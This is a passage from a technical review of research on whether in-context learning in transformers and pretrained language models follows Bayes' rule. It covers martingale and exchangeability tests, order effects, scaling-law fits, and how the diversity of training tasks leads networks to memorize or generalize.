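In two of their other tests, the network closely matched a Bayesian predictor's specific gains and losses. In the first, all tokens in a source tended to be followed by the same few tokens, so the next token was partly predictable even after a context that had not yet occurred in the sequence. After such contexts, the network saved 0.793 bits over a uniform guess, and the ideal predictor saved 0.799. A network trained on sources without this shared preference saved almost nothing, as expected. In the second test, the source changed partway through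 the sequence, which had never happened in training. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source should have twice as much extra loss when two independent parts of the source change as when one does. The calculated extra loss for two changes was 0.345 bits per token, and the network's was 0.350.

Training can also make a network output the posterior itself. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior over a statistical model's unknown quantities. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method. But Reuter and colleagues designed the training to produce posterior samples. Next-token training requires only forecasts, so their result doesn't show whether it also produces something like a posterior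 inside the network.

### Beliefs in a transformer's activations

Predicting later tokens well can require information that the next-token forecast doesn't contain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point knows after "01" that the random bit is next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The forecast is 50 per cent in both cases, but a good predictor has to distinguish them, because only in the first case is the token after next certain to be a 0.

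The full description of such an observer is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the update is

η′ = ηT(x) ÷ (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

This is Bayes' rule combined with one step of the hidden process. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used, the beliefs reachable through token sequences form a fractal.

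They trained a transformer to predict this source's tokens, recorded its 64-dimensional last-layer activations, and used linear regression to look for a projection onto a plane that maps each activation to the correct belief. The projection showed the fractal, which emerged only gradually during training. This rules out the explanation that applied to Mikulik and colleagues' untrained networks. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to a single point when they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs.

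A second source emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on both, so many distinct beliefs lead to the same next-token forecast. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only loosely followed distances between forecasts (R² of 0.31). The beliefs could be read from all layers taken together but not from the last layer alone, where distinctions between beliefs with the same forecast no longer matter for the next token.

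These experiments show that next-token training can produce an internal posterior, at least in small transformers. But the posterior is over the current state of a single process that generated every training sequence, which is simpler than inferring which of many concepts governs a prompt. The linear read-out also shows only that the information is present, not that the network's later computations use it.

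### A policy chosen before any prompt arrives

Decision theorists distinguish between updating on evidence as it comes in and choosing a policy in advance. Training selects a policy, which is a rule that specifies an output for every possible context. Ortega and colleagues write the training objective as choosing, from all the policies available to the network, the one with the lowest loss averaged over tasks and sequences. When a prompt arrives, the network returns the output that this policy specifies for that context.

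The two approaches often coincide. The expected loss of a policy is a sum over contexts,

Σ_c P(c) × (expected loss of the forecast given after c)

If the policy can specify a forecast for each context independently, the sum is minimized by minimizing each term separately. P(c) only multiplies its term by a positive constant, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. The best forecast after c is therefore the posterior predictive, the same forecast someone would get by waiting for c and then applying Bayes' rule.

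This argument requires that the policy can treat every context separately, which a network with limited capacity cannot do. For example, if a predictor receives only the most recent flip and is trained on the coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, its best forecast after a head is a 0.68 probability of another head, the average frequency with which heads follow heads. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives almost exactly 0.8, but this predictor still gives 0.68, so the best policy available to it differs from Bayes' rule. Mikulik and colleagues saw the same effect in networks restricted to a short window of recent observations. These networks did much worse than the LSTMs. Müller and colleagues prove that the best network gives the posterior predictive only if some setting of the weights can represent it.

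Training also has to find that setting, and more data helps little if the network lacks capacity. In Feder and Urbanke's experiment with changing token assignments, quadrupling the two-layer network's training reduced its excess over the ideal loss only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the eight-layer network's training reduced its excess from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

The sum over contexts also shows that the derivation does not constrain forecasts after contexts with probability zero. Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The context "heads, tails" then has probability zero. Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the corresponding term drops out of the training loss, so the loss is the same whatever the network forecasts after "heads, tails". The network still outputs a forecast, which depends on its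 architecture, its initial weights and how the optimisation procedure generalises from the contexts that did occur.

Contexts with a tiny positive probability are nearly as unconstrained in practice. With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, 50 heads in 100 flips has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, although it is the most likely outcome for a fair coin. Bayes' rule still gives a forecast, which is 0.5 by symmetry, but a network could train on billions of sequences that include no such case. Prompts from unfamiliar tasks are typically of this kind. The derivation shows how the ideal predictor would respond to them, but it gives little reason to expect a trained network to respond the same way.

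Some networks still match the Bayesian predictor on sequences that were extremely improbable under their training distribution, as Feder and Urbanke's did in the scrambled-label test. The training loss did not enforce this match. The network had probably learned a procedure for accumulating counts and turning them into forecasts, and that procedure also worked on the improbable sequences.

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) reports a departure from the ideal predictor in a similar situation. Zhu and colleagues note that ordinary training fixes the prior in the weights, and they make it adjustable by placing 20 datasets from related tasks at the start of the prompt. Their transformer infers the tasks' shared prior from these datasets and applies it to a new task. For priors within the training range, the transformer's forecasts on linear regression nearly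 matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian method, which treats the prior itself as unknown. When the prior was outside the range and the new task had few examples, the transformer was more accurate than that method, which could consider only priors within the range. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the transformer extrapolates across priors.

In their weather experiment, by contrast, two additional datasets in the prompt improved predictions only for networks trained on temperatures from across 2019. For networks trained only on the first half of the year and tested on the second, the additional datasets raised the average log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). In regression experiments with a finite list of training tasks, some networks predict as if their prior covered tasks that were not on the list.

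Such departures make the closure claim hard to test. Bayes' rule gives no forecast after a context with zero training probability, so neither a sensible forecast nor a useless one shows whether the network follows the rule. After a context with a small positive probability, the rule does give a forecast, which can be compared with the network's if someone can compute it. Nobody can do this for pretrained language models, so tests of whether they update as Bayes' rule requires have to rely on properties that every Bayesian predictor shares.

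## Do pretrained language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

This question has three versions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether a model updates exactly, meaning that all its forecasts are posterior predictives from one fixed prior. The second is whether its forecasts are near-Bayesian, meaning that their log loss is only slightly higher than such a predictor's. The third is whether it updates from the pretraining prior, meaning that the prior implied by its forecasts matches the mix of tasks in its training text. Researchers can test some consequences of exact updating without knowing any prior, provided that the order of the data carries no information.

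### Imagining the next flip

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of its items. A reasoner who treats coin flips this way gives "heads, heads, tails" the same probability as "tails, heads, heads". A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti links this symmetry to Bayesian inference. If an endless sequence is exchangeable, then for some prior π its probabilities have the form

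P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) × π(θ) dθ

For coin flips, θ is the coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads. A forecaster that respects exchangeability therefore behaves as if it had a prior over biases, whether or not it stores one.

Suppose a reasoner with a uniform prior has seen three heads and one tail. The forecast for heads is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 2/3. If the reasoner imagines one more flip before forecasting, that flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21, which is still 2/3.

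This is the martingale property, which holds when imagining further data leaves a forecast unchanged on average. The weighted average of 5/7 and 4/7 is the reasoner's probability, given the first four flips, that the sixth is heads. Exchangeability requires this to equal the probability that the fifth is heads. A language model can generate the imagined flips itself, so an experimenter can test for the property without knowing the model's prior.

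A model that fails the check is not doing exact Bayesian updating over hypotheses in which the order of the observations is irrelevant. It might still be doing Bayesian updating with a prior that allows the coin to change over time, and any predictor counts as Bayesian if the term is used loosely enough.

### The first large test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates the test with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's average forecast shifts as it generates imaginary patients, it has changed its estimate without receiving any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

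They used three kinds of synthetic data:

- flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in words, in which a fictitious disease occurs in 70 per cent of patients with fever and 30 per cent of those without

The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the data were independent and identically distributed. In the coin and number experiments, the model received 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as those observations.

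Two statistics measured violations. T₁ is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, so it picks up a steady drift. T₂ is the average of

(next value − value k steps later) × current value

For coin flips coded as 0 and 1, one of the two test statistics compares how often a head is followed by another head on the next flip with how often it is followed by one k flips later. Both test statistics should be close to zero if the model updates as Bayes' rule requires. To see how much they vary by chance, Falck and colleagues computed them on 300 simulated sets of continuations from a Bayesian reference model.

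On coin flips, the models mostly stayed within the expected range when the continuations were short, though GPT-4 did not for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent in longer continuations. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated 1,000 flips after seeing 100, their output drifted steadily towards 1. Some failure in long continuations is unsurprising, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error over 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on the short continuations.

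The models failed more clearly on the other data. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 violated the property even in short continuations. GPT-3.5 failed in a different way. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows that each draw has a variance of 1 must forecast a variance above 1 to allow for uncertainty about the mean. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference.

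The third measurement, T₃, concerned uncertainty. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured the spread of these estimates. For a Bayesian, the spread shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the number of observed flips n grows. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst in the study. They were also the only models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), so this tuning may have made the deviations worse.

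Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results are strong evidence that these models, which date from 2020 to 2023, do not update exactly as Bayes' rule requires on exchangeable data. But the models' forecasts could still be nearly Bayesian, especially on coins. The results also give almost no information about which prior a model has, because the range of T₁ and T₂ expected from a Bayesian with a Beta(1, 11) prior, which strongly favours tails, differs by only about 0.0001 from the range expected under a uniform prior. After 15 heads in 50 flips, however, the two priors give heads a probability of 0.26 and 0.31 on the next flip.

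Small violations are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2025) reports that even prior-data fitted networks, which are trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, become slightly less uncertain on average over the first few imagined observations before they settle.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a similar pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B the same question repeatedly, leaving earlier answers in the prompt. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the list of answers with a few drawn separately from the same model reduced the drift.

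Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it. A stable average also does not mean that the answers are correct. On commonsense questions, the distribution that Llama reached without the added answers favoured the correct option 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered once. Copying could also keep the average stable. A model that chose each new answer by repeating a random earlier one would behave like the urn described above, which satisfies the martingale property exactly.

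A related test doesn't require exchangeability and concerns belief in a single claim. If a reasoner assigns a claim a probability of 70 per cent but expects to raise it to 80 per cent after further thought, the 70 per cent was too low. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to models that reason in text or debate a copy of themselves. It measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief changes, since a Bayesian's starting belief should not.

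### Skewed priors or short memories

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their coin-flip study to skewed priors, such as the initial lean towards heads, rather than to faulty updating. Model size made little difference across a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest was, if anything, slightly worse at using the flips as evidence.

The study's discounting fits complicate this diagnosis. For the coin whose bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary updating has γ = 1. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.33 for OLMoE.

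With γ = 0.88, the counts never amount to more than about eight flips of evidence, and the prior has almost no influence after 50 flips. If models discount this strongly on steady coins too, a short memory can explain why their forecasts were still off after 100 flips, but a skewed prior cannot. The forecast would keep following the most recent flips, so for a coin with a bias of 0.2 it would typically miss by about 0.1, however long the prompt was.

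Discounting also makes order matter. Starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, an updater with γ = 0.88 forecasts 0.65 after "heads, heads, heads, tails" and 0.72 after "tails, heads, heads, heads". Yet it passes the martingale test exactly. If the counts are a and b, the forecast is m = a ÷ (a + b), and the average forecast after one imagined flip is

(γa + m) ÷ (γ(a + b) + 1) = m

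T₁ and T₂ would therefore miss this violation of exchangeability. T₃ could reveal it, because the uncertainty of an updater with a fixed memory stops shrinking. This may partly explain why uncertainty fell too slowly in two of the models Falck and colleagues tested.

Discounting older flips is an error if the coin's bias is assumed to be constant. A Bayesian who thought the bias might change would also give recent flips more weight, and the bias did change in this experiment. The fits are therefore evidence against exact Bayesian updating under the assumption of a constant bias. The initial lean towards heads is evidence about the prior, but neither result shows that the prior came from the pretraining text.

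### What does order sensitivity cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability. They argue that the violation should be measured by how much it increases log loss, since log loss is how one scores a forecaster. As in Feder and Urbanke's experiments, they measure the excess loss relative to a Bayesian predictor.

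Chlon and colleagues split this loss into two parts. After three heads and one tail, the Bayesian forecast is 0.667, while the discounting updater above forecasts 0.65 under one order of the flips and 0.72 under another. These forecasts lose 0.0012 and 0.0089 bits relative to the Bayesian one, or 0.0050 on average. Averaging the two forecasts before scoring them reduces the loss to 0.0008 bits. The other 0.0042 bits come from relying on a single arbitrary order.

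After 256 flips, Chlon and colleagues measured an excess loss of 0.020 bits for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The scored forecasts include 1 per cent of a uniform distribution to prevent extreme losses.

These numbers are small, but a Bayesian who had seen 256 flips would lose even less. After n flips, a Bayesian loses about 0.72 ÷ n bits on the next one because the coin's bias is still uncertain, which is 0.003 bits at n = 256. By this approximation, the smaller Qwen model forecast about as well as a Bayesian who had seen 30 flips, and the larger one about as well as a Bayesian who had seen 50. Most of the shortfall seems to arise because the order of the flips affects the models' forecasts. When Chlon and colleagues averaged forecasts over different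 orders, the divergence fell to 0.002 and 0.001 bits, though they computed this divergence in the opposite direction, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The match at 256 flips is also weak evidence for Bayesian updating, because reporting the share of heads so far gives almost the same forecast. The two methods differ when there are only a few flips. After two heads in a row, the raw share predicts heads with certainty, while a Bayesian forecast still gives tails some probability. After four flips, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw share. They were only 0.017 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the add-one rule, (n + 1) ÷ (t + 2), but that rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior. These results support the claim that the forecasts are near-Bayesian, but provide little evidence about which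 prior produces them.

Order sensitivity depends on how a network encodes position. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips and found that those without position information made the same forecast whatever the order of the flips. In the smaller Qwen model, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variance across orders by a factor of 21. But the average loss rose slightly, so reducing order effects in a trained model does not necessarily bring it closer to the Bayesian forecast.

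They also tested whether the model uses its counts to make forecasts. They took the part of its activations that carried the counts for one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another. In the coin task, this moved the second prompt's forecast 85 to 88 per cent of the way to the first's, while random substitutions of the same size had almost no effect. Merely keeping every history distinct, as an untrained network can, would not explain this result. It suggests that something like the counts in a Beta prior influences the forecast, though a discounting updater would use counts too.

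Sensitivity to order raises a model's loss more on some tasks than on others. On a broad multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the smaller Qwen model's loss by only 0.002 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When the reordered items were pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for that model and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

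*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports larger order effects in simulated trials. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the models' conviction probabilities fell sharply, though the order should not have mattered. Telling the models to update as Bayesians did not remove the effect. The larger models' beliefs still correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors.

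### Inferring a hidden cause and using it

*BayesBench* covers seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In its coin task, the larger models tended to overshoot, while the smaller ones often stayed too close to one half. Some smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived one at a time over a conversation rather than in one prompt. The paper calls the agreement Gupta and colleagues found "highly circumstantial".

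A second task tests inferring a hidden cause separately from using it to predict. The model reads a user's ratings of up to 50 anonymised films, infers which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 means a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
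|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were generally better at identifying the user's type, but their rating forecasts were further from the Bayesian forecast. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because the Bayesian reference had each type's full rating distribution and the models had only averages. Still, the pattern does not fit Xie and colleagues' account, in which better inference about the type should also improve the forecast.

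These models are small by current standards, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares answering with and without reasoning on a protein-identification task and a version of twenty questions. Without reasoning, models diverged widely from the Bayesian reference after only a few observations, while modern reasoning models stayed close to it regardless of the number of observations. The reasoning models reconstructed the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

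When a current model works through the calculation in text, it can update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. It does this by applying a rule it knows to an explicit set of candidates, which is a different ability from the one that the theory of latent concepts describes. The result is therefore not evidence about whether the model's immediate forecasts come from a prior over pretraining tasks.

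### Fitting a prior to the learning curve

If in-context learning is Bayesian, the accuracy of a model should rise with the number of examples along a predictable curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived its shape. In a simple version, an example has probability P₊ under the right task and P₋ under the alternatives, and the corresponding priors are ρ₊ and ρ₋. After n such examples, the probability of the next one is

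(ρ₊ × P₊ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ₋ × P₋ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (ρ₊ × P₊ⁿ + ρ₋ × P₋ⁿ)

This is the posterior predictive again, with n identical updates. If the right task has a prior of 0.1, and P₊ and P₋ are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is 0.26 with no examples, 0.38 with one, 0.58 with two and 0.73 with three, then levels off near 0.8. When fitting real curves, Arora and colleagues also multiply n by an efficiency factor, because some examples are more informative than others.

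The researchers first tested the law on small transformers trained on GINC, the dataset with five artificial concepts. When they fitted each curve to its first 5 per cent and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for a power law and 8.1 and 11.4 per cent for two other formulas. Efficiency was higher for longer examples. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, like the mix of concepts in the training data. Because the researchers knew that mix, the similarity is some evidence that the models update from the pretraining prior itself.

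On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law's advantage disappeared. Its average error was 16.3 per cent, while the four formulas ranged from 16.0 to 16.8 per cent, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it. They also could not check the fitted priors, because the training mix was unknown.

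### Can any of these tests show that the space is closed?

Good forecasts of coin flips are consistent both with a model selecting among hypotheses it learned in pretraining and with it forming new ones. Web text presumably includes examples of coins with many different biases, so a model pretrained on it doesn't need a new hypothesis to learn a coin's bias from a prompt.

Martingale tests do not distinguish between the two readings either. Suppose a reasoner is certain that a coin is fair, but would start to consider a bias towards tails after a long run of tails, and a bias towards heads after a long run of heads. In continuations generated from the initial forecast of 0.5, the two kinds of run are equally common and their effects cancel, so T₁ stays near zero even though the hypothesis space grows. A model can also fail the test without adding a hypothesis. The drift towards 1 over 1,000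 generated flips looks more like an accumulating error than the effect of a new hypothesis.

Even recovering a model's prior would not settle whether it updates as Bayes' rule requires. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the priors of small transformers trained on known tasks. They have a network generate many long sequences of coin flips from an empty prompt and record the share of heads in each. By de Finetti's theorem, the distribution of these shares is the network's prior over the coin's bias. It can distinguish priors that give the same first forecast. A reasoner who is certain that a coin is fair and one with a uniform prior over its bias both start by giving heads a probability of 0.5, but the shares cluster around 0.5 for the first and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the second.

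For a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the recovered posterior closely followed the correct one, Beta(6, 28). This is more direct evidence of updating from the pretraining prior than a match between forecasts. But the method relies on exchangeability, which pretrained language models violate. It also converts every generated sequence into a bias between 0 and 1, so a strictly alternating sequence would register as a fair coin. The experimenter chooses the hypothesis space in advance, as with the list of tasks in a fitted scaling law.

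## How can training on a finite set of tasks yield skill at new ones?

When researchers generate the training data themselves, they know every task in it and can calculate what a reasoner should predict if its prior covers only those tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with such a reasoner in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Transformers trained on few tasks matched the reasoner, but those trained on many did much better than it on tasks that were not in the training data.

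A task in this experiment is a set of eight coefficients w that turn eight input numbers x into one output, y = w·x + noise. The term w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from the same task, and the network predicts each output from the pairs before it.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew the coefficients of M tasks from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise. The eight-layer transformer therefore trained on the same tasks repeatedly but never on the same sequence twice. Task diversity here means M, the number of training tasks. The new test tasks came from the same normal distribution.

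### Two ideal predictors

The training loss was the squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the average output under the posterior predictive. Two priors matter here. The first gives equal probability to the M training tasks and none to any other task. Its estimate of the coefficients is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²)

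In the memorizing predictor, i indexes the training tasks, j indexes the pairs in the prompt, σ² is the noise variance, and the pᵢ add up to one.

The second prior is the whole normal distribution from which the training tasks came. Its estimate is

w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X has one row of inputs for each pair, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It fits a line or plane to the data while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero. This is the generalizing predictor, and no training task appears in its formula.

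Suppose a task has only one coefficient, the slope of a line, and the training slopes are 1 and −1. A prompt from a line with slope 3 contains two points, both at x = 1 and y = 3. The slope 1 misses each point by 2, so its weight is proportional to exp(−(4 + 4) ÷ 0.5), or e⁻¹⁶. The slope −1 misses each point by 4, which gives e⁻⁶⁴. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the slope 1 and forecasts about 1 at x = 1. Ridge regression forecasts (3 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.25), or about 2.67. After ten such points, ridge regression forecasts about 2.93, while the memorizing predictor still forecasts about 1, just as the reasoner without the 0.2 coin kept forecasting one half.

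### A threshold in the number of tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its forecasts moved towards those of ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, because enough tasks leave few gaps between them, but the network did so with far fewer tasks.

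Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training made the network more like the memorizing predictor, as one would expect from more practice on each task. Above the threshold, the extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they used larger batches or more training steps.

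The number of training tasks required about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. If the network had succeeded simply because every new task lay close to some training task, the number required should have grown exponentially with the number of coefficients.

Another possible explanation is that a network cannot store thousands of tasks precisely, so it relies on approximate versions of them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the network still did better than this modified predictor.

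The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold but made forecasts above the threshold less like those of ridge regression. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer network had no clear effect. Limited capacity seems to help a network generalize from fewer tasks, although the small network was less accurate overall.

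### In what sense is this non-Bayesian?

The memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. Above the threshold, the network's loss on the training tasks was higher than this minimum, but its loss on new tasks was much lower than the memorizing predictor's. If training had fully minimized the loss, the network would have failed on the new tasks. Because the network's loss stayed above the minimum, Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining distribution.

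The memorizing predictor gives a definite forecast for every prompt, because normally distributed noise can take any value and so every prompt has a positive probability density under the training distribution. Undefined forecasts therefore cannot explain why the network's forecasts differed from the predictor's. They differed even on prompts from the network's training tasks.

Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor with a normal prior, so the experiment is evidence only against the claim that the prior is the pretraining distribution. It has little bearing on closure, since the support of that normal prior already included the slope 3.

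### A weighted average of both predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. They treat training itself as a kind of inference in which the two predictors are the hypotheses. They tested this idea on transformers in three settings.

| Setting | Prompt | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
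|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Balls drawn with replacement from one urn | Infers which training urn produced the draws | Adds one to the count of each colour and forecasts the resulting shares |
| Regression | Inputs and outputs of one linear function | Averages the training functions by fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then a noisy copy of one of them | Compares the copy with items learned in training | Compares the copy with items in the prompt |

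In their model, the network's forecast is

p × (memorizing forecast) + (1 − p) × (generalizing forecast)

and training determines the weight p through the equation

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_gen − L_mem) − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The first term on the right is the evidence from training, where N is the number of training steps and L is each predictor's average loss on the training data. The second term comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. K is a predictor's complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing its code and stored data and taking the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor stores every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The three constants are fitted to the network's forecasts. α allows for learning that slows during training, β sets how strongly complexity counts,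 and γ scales the evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, γ is 1, the memorizing predictor's loss is lower by 0.1, and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps, the log odds are 100 × 0.1 − 20 = −10, so the network follows the generalizing predictor almost completely. After 40,000 steps, the log odds are zero and the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, the log odds are +10 and the memorizing predictor dominates.

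The model fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the prompt length, the number of dimensions and the network's width, and fitted the constants separately for each of 72 combinations, each covering 11 training runs. On average the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the regression forecasts. The rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the agreement score for classification was 0.92. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, so complexity counted for less and they memorized more. This is consistent with the lower threshold of Raventós and colleagues' small network. The complexity estimate is cruder than this fit implies, because in three classification conditions Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

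The average also differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, because p depends on the training, not on the prompt. If p is 0.99 in the example with slopes of 1 and −1, the averaged forecast is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.67, or 1.02. But the two points at y = 3 are about 100,000 times as probable under the normal prior as under the list of two slopes. A Bayesian reasoner who began 99 per cent sure that the slope was on the list would therefore end up with odds of about 1,100 to 1 against it, and would forecast nearly 2.67. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks, where the two calculations should rarely differ this much. How well the formula describes a network's response to a new task is an open question, which they leave to later work.

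### Does generalization last?

According to the formula, a network that generalizes early in training can lose this ability later. Singh and colleagues drew attention to this effect, called transient generalization, in 2023 with a classification task. Wurgaft and colleagues found it in all three of their settings at moderate numbers of tasks. Performance on new tasks first improved and then worsened, while the training loss kept falling. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the same pattern in the regression task and also explains it by a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that, in a simplified model that can be analysed mathematically, test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

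A longer list of tasks delays the change because it makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces that predictor's advantage in loss. In the invented example, doubling the complexity term to 40 moves the crossover from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the loss advantage also halves, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. An apparent threshold could therefore be a crossover that lies beyond the end of the experiment.

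Raventós and colleagues had considered whether insufficient training explained the threshold. They trained their small network for up to two million steps, and the threshold did not move. For lists of up to about 2¹⁰ tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. By that rule, networks with somewhat longer lists should also have started to move away from ridge regression before training ended, but they kept approaching it. They took this as evidence that insufficient training was not the whole explanation.

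Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion because it relies only on the distance to ridge regression. In their experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorizing one. For example, if the two predictors are 10 units apart, a network might go from 3 units away from ridge regression and 11 from the memorizing predictor to 2 and 9. It is now closer to ridge regression, but its relative position has shifted towards memorizing. They expect an eventual crossover, though their runs of 100,000 steps did not reach it at these task counts. Some of their networks also stopped improving before they fully matched the memorizing predictor, which the formula does not allow for.

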